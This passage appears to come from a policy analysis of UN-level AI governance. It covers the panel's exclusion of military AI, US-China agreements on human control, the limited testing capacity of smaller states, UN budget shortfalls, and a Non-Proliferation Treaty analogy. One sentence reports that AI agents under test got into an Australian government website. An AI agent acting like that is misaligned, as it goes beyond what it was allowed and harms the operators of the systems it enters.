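Excluding military AI from the Panel's mandate was a reasonable concession to get a panel at all, but it leaves gaps in any projection the Panel might make. For example, in the OECD's scenarios, progress could slow because investors stop paying for ever larger training runs. An army that considers AI essential to winning a war would not need those runs to make a profit, so military demand could keep progress going after commercial demand weakened. The Panel cannot assess how likely that is.

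The military exclusion also hides some of the technology. The 500 largest known supercomputers do not include secret ones. If a defence ministry had a more capable model than any company, the published trend would understate what AI could already do. Armed forces also buy or adapt commercial models, so the Panel can examine how a model behaves in a hospital but not in a command centre. It has concluded that even the misuse of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its mandate where it concerns the military.

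Military AI also makes restraint harder. If the United States and China agreed to limit only civilian training, each would wonder whether the other had moved the work to a military laboratory. That doubt would lower p in the payoff table, and inspectors who could not enter military sites would do little to raise it.

The United States and China do discuss AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency's account was less specific, mentioning only security risks and human control. The word "major" could leave many actions outside the limit on autonomy, such as a drone strike or a cyberattack. No international scientific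 body is responsible for telling other governments whether either side is keeping to the agreement.

### Countries with little power over frontier AI

The Panel cites a UN trade body's finding that 61% of the UN's members (118 countries, mostly in the Global South) were not engaged in the main discussions of AI governance. The count covered seven initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD, and predates the Global Dialogue's first meeting. Many of those countries have now attended a meeting, but attending does not give them people who can test AI models.

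Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A skilled evaluator can usually earn far more at an AI company than in a ministry. A government without such staff cannot check projections of AI progress itself, and it may reasonably decide not to trust any of them.

Even a well-informed small state has little reason to put frontier AI first. If the computing power outside the United States and China were divided equally among the other 191 countries, each would have about 0.05% of the world total. A country with that share would not make the world safer by stopping all AI training, but if its diplomats spent their time obtaining 50 places on training courses or a discount on computing power, people at home would notice the benefits within a year.

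Dependence on the leading countries also discourages criticism. Besides WAICO, governments can join Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. Kazakhstan joined both, a sensible way to avoid relying on one supplier. But a country that hopes for American chips or Chinese training is unlikely to lead a campaign for inspections of either country.

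Perhaps the most persuasive argument for paying for capacity first is that governments with staff who can test AI systems and respond to incidents can judge projections for themselves. The same staff could also check the AI systems that hospitals and tax offices already buy, so the money would not be wasted if progress stalled. The Panel suggests that coalitions of countries may need to pool computing power, data and talent. A testing team shared by 15 Caribbean states, for instance, would need perhaps 20 people in total, and few of those states could employ that many alone.

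### Who pays

The UN has very little money for any of this. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, and members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion in unpaid contributions, most of it from the United States. In January Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". The UN's rules make the shortage worse by requiring it to credit members for unspent money, even when the money went unspent only because members never paid it.

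The penalty for not paying UN contributions is weak against a large country. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. On the day the Assembly appointed the Panel, it noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. If the United States reached the limit, it would lose one of 193 votes in the Assembly but keep its veto in the Security Council.

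The Panel has to draw on these shrinking resources, so it also needs donors. Voluntary funding lets supporters act without waiting for the United States, but it also lets donors choose which work to support. A donor worried about child safety might fund a brief on that subject, while nobody funds one on the pace of AI progress. Multi-year funding that isn't tied to a topic would protect the Panel better than a larger sum for a single project.

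The proposed Global Fund for AI has a target of $3 billion, almost as much as the UN's annual regular budget, so the UN could not pay for it by cutting other work. The American alternative is also modest so far. The State Department expected to award three grants of $1 million to $50 million each under Pax Silica, mainly for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Neither sum is large enough to let most countries assess frontier AI independently.

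### Whether the UN is the wrong place

One objection to making AI rules at the UN is that they should come from governments answerable to their own voters. Kratsios made this argument at the Security Council, and it has some force. A legislature can weigh jobs, privacy and safety for its own people, and voters can remove it if it gets the balance wrong, but they have no such power over a UN agency.

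But national laws do not stop AI agents from acting across borders. Australia's parliament can regulate what companies do in Australia but not how OpenAI tests agents in California, and those agents got into an Australian government website. When the Panel's members were appointed, Spain's ambassador said that AI created an interdependence no state could govern alone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in the interview that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards. An agreement among only the countries with frontier laboratories would therefore miss many of those risks.

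The United States has advised the UN to stick to peace and security, but that advice is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of military AI. A government that took the advice seriously would propose lifting the exclusion.

Another objection is that if only two countries can slow frontier AI, involving 191 others adds delay without adding much control. The participants Tanner and colleagues describe doubted, in July, that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents that involve open models. The hotline came out of a summit in Washington that same month, which supports their view. One participant thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

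Guterres accepts part of this criticism. In Bridgetown, where he asked governments for a framework within a year, he said that global institutions still reflected the world of 1945 and needed reform, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Reform of the Security Council would need the consent of its five permanent members, so governments cannot wait for it before making AI policy.

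The history of nuclear weapons suggests that governments can use both venues. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries won changes that gave them reasons to sign, including stronger language on disarmament and on access to peaceful nuclear technology. In June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and most of the world eventually joined.

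The equivalent for AI would be for the United States and China to agree on how to test a model or what counts as an incident, then offer their agreement to other countries through the UN. Developing countries would probably ask for computing power and training in return, as non-nuclear states asked for reactors. The two governments have not yet published a draft agreement on either subject.
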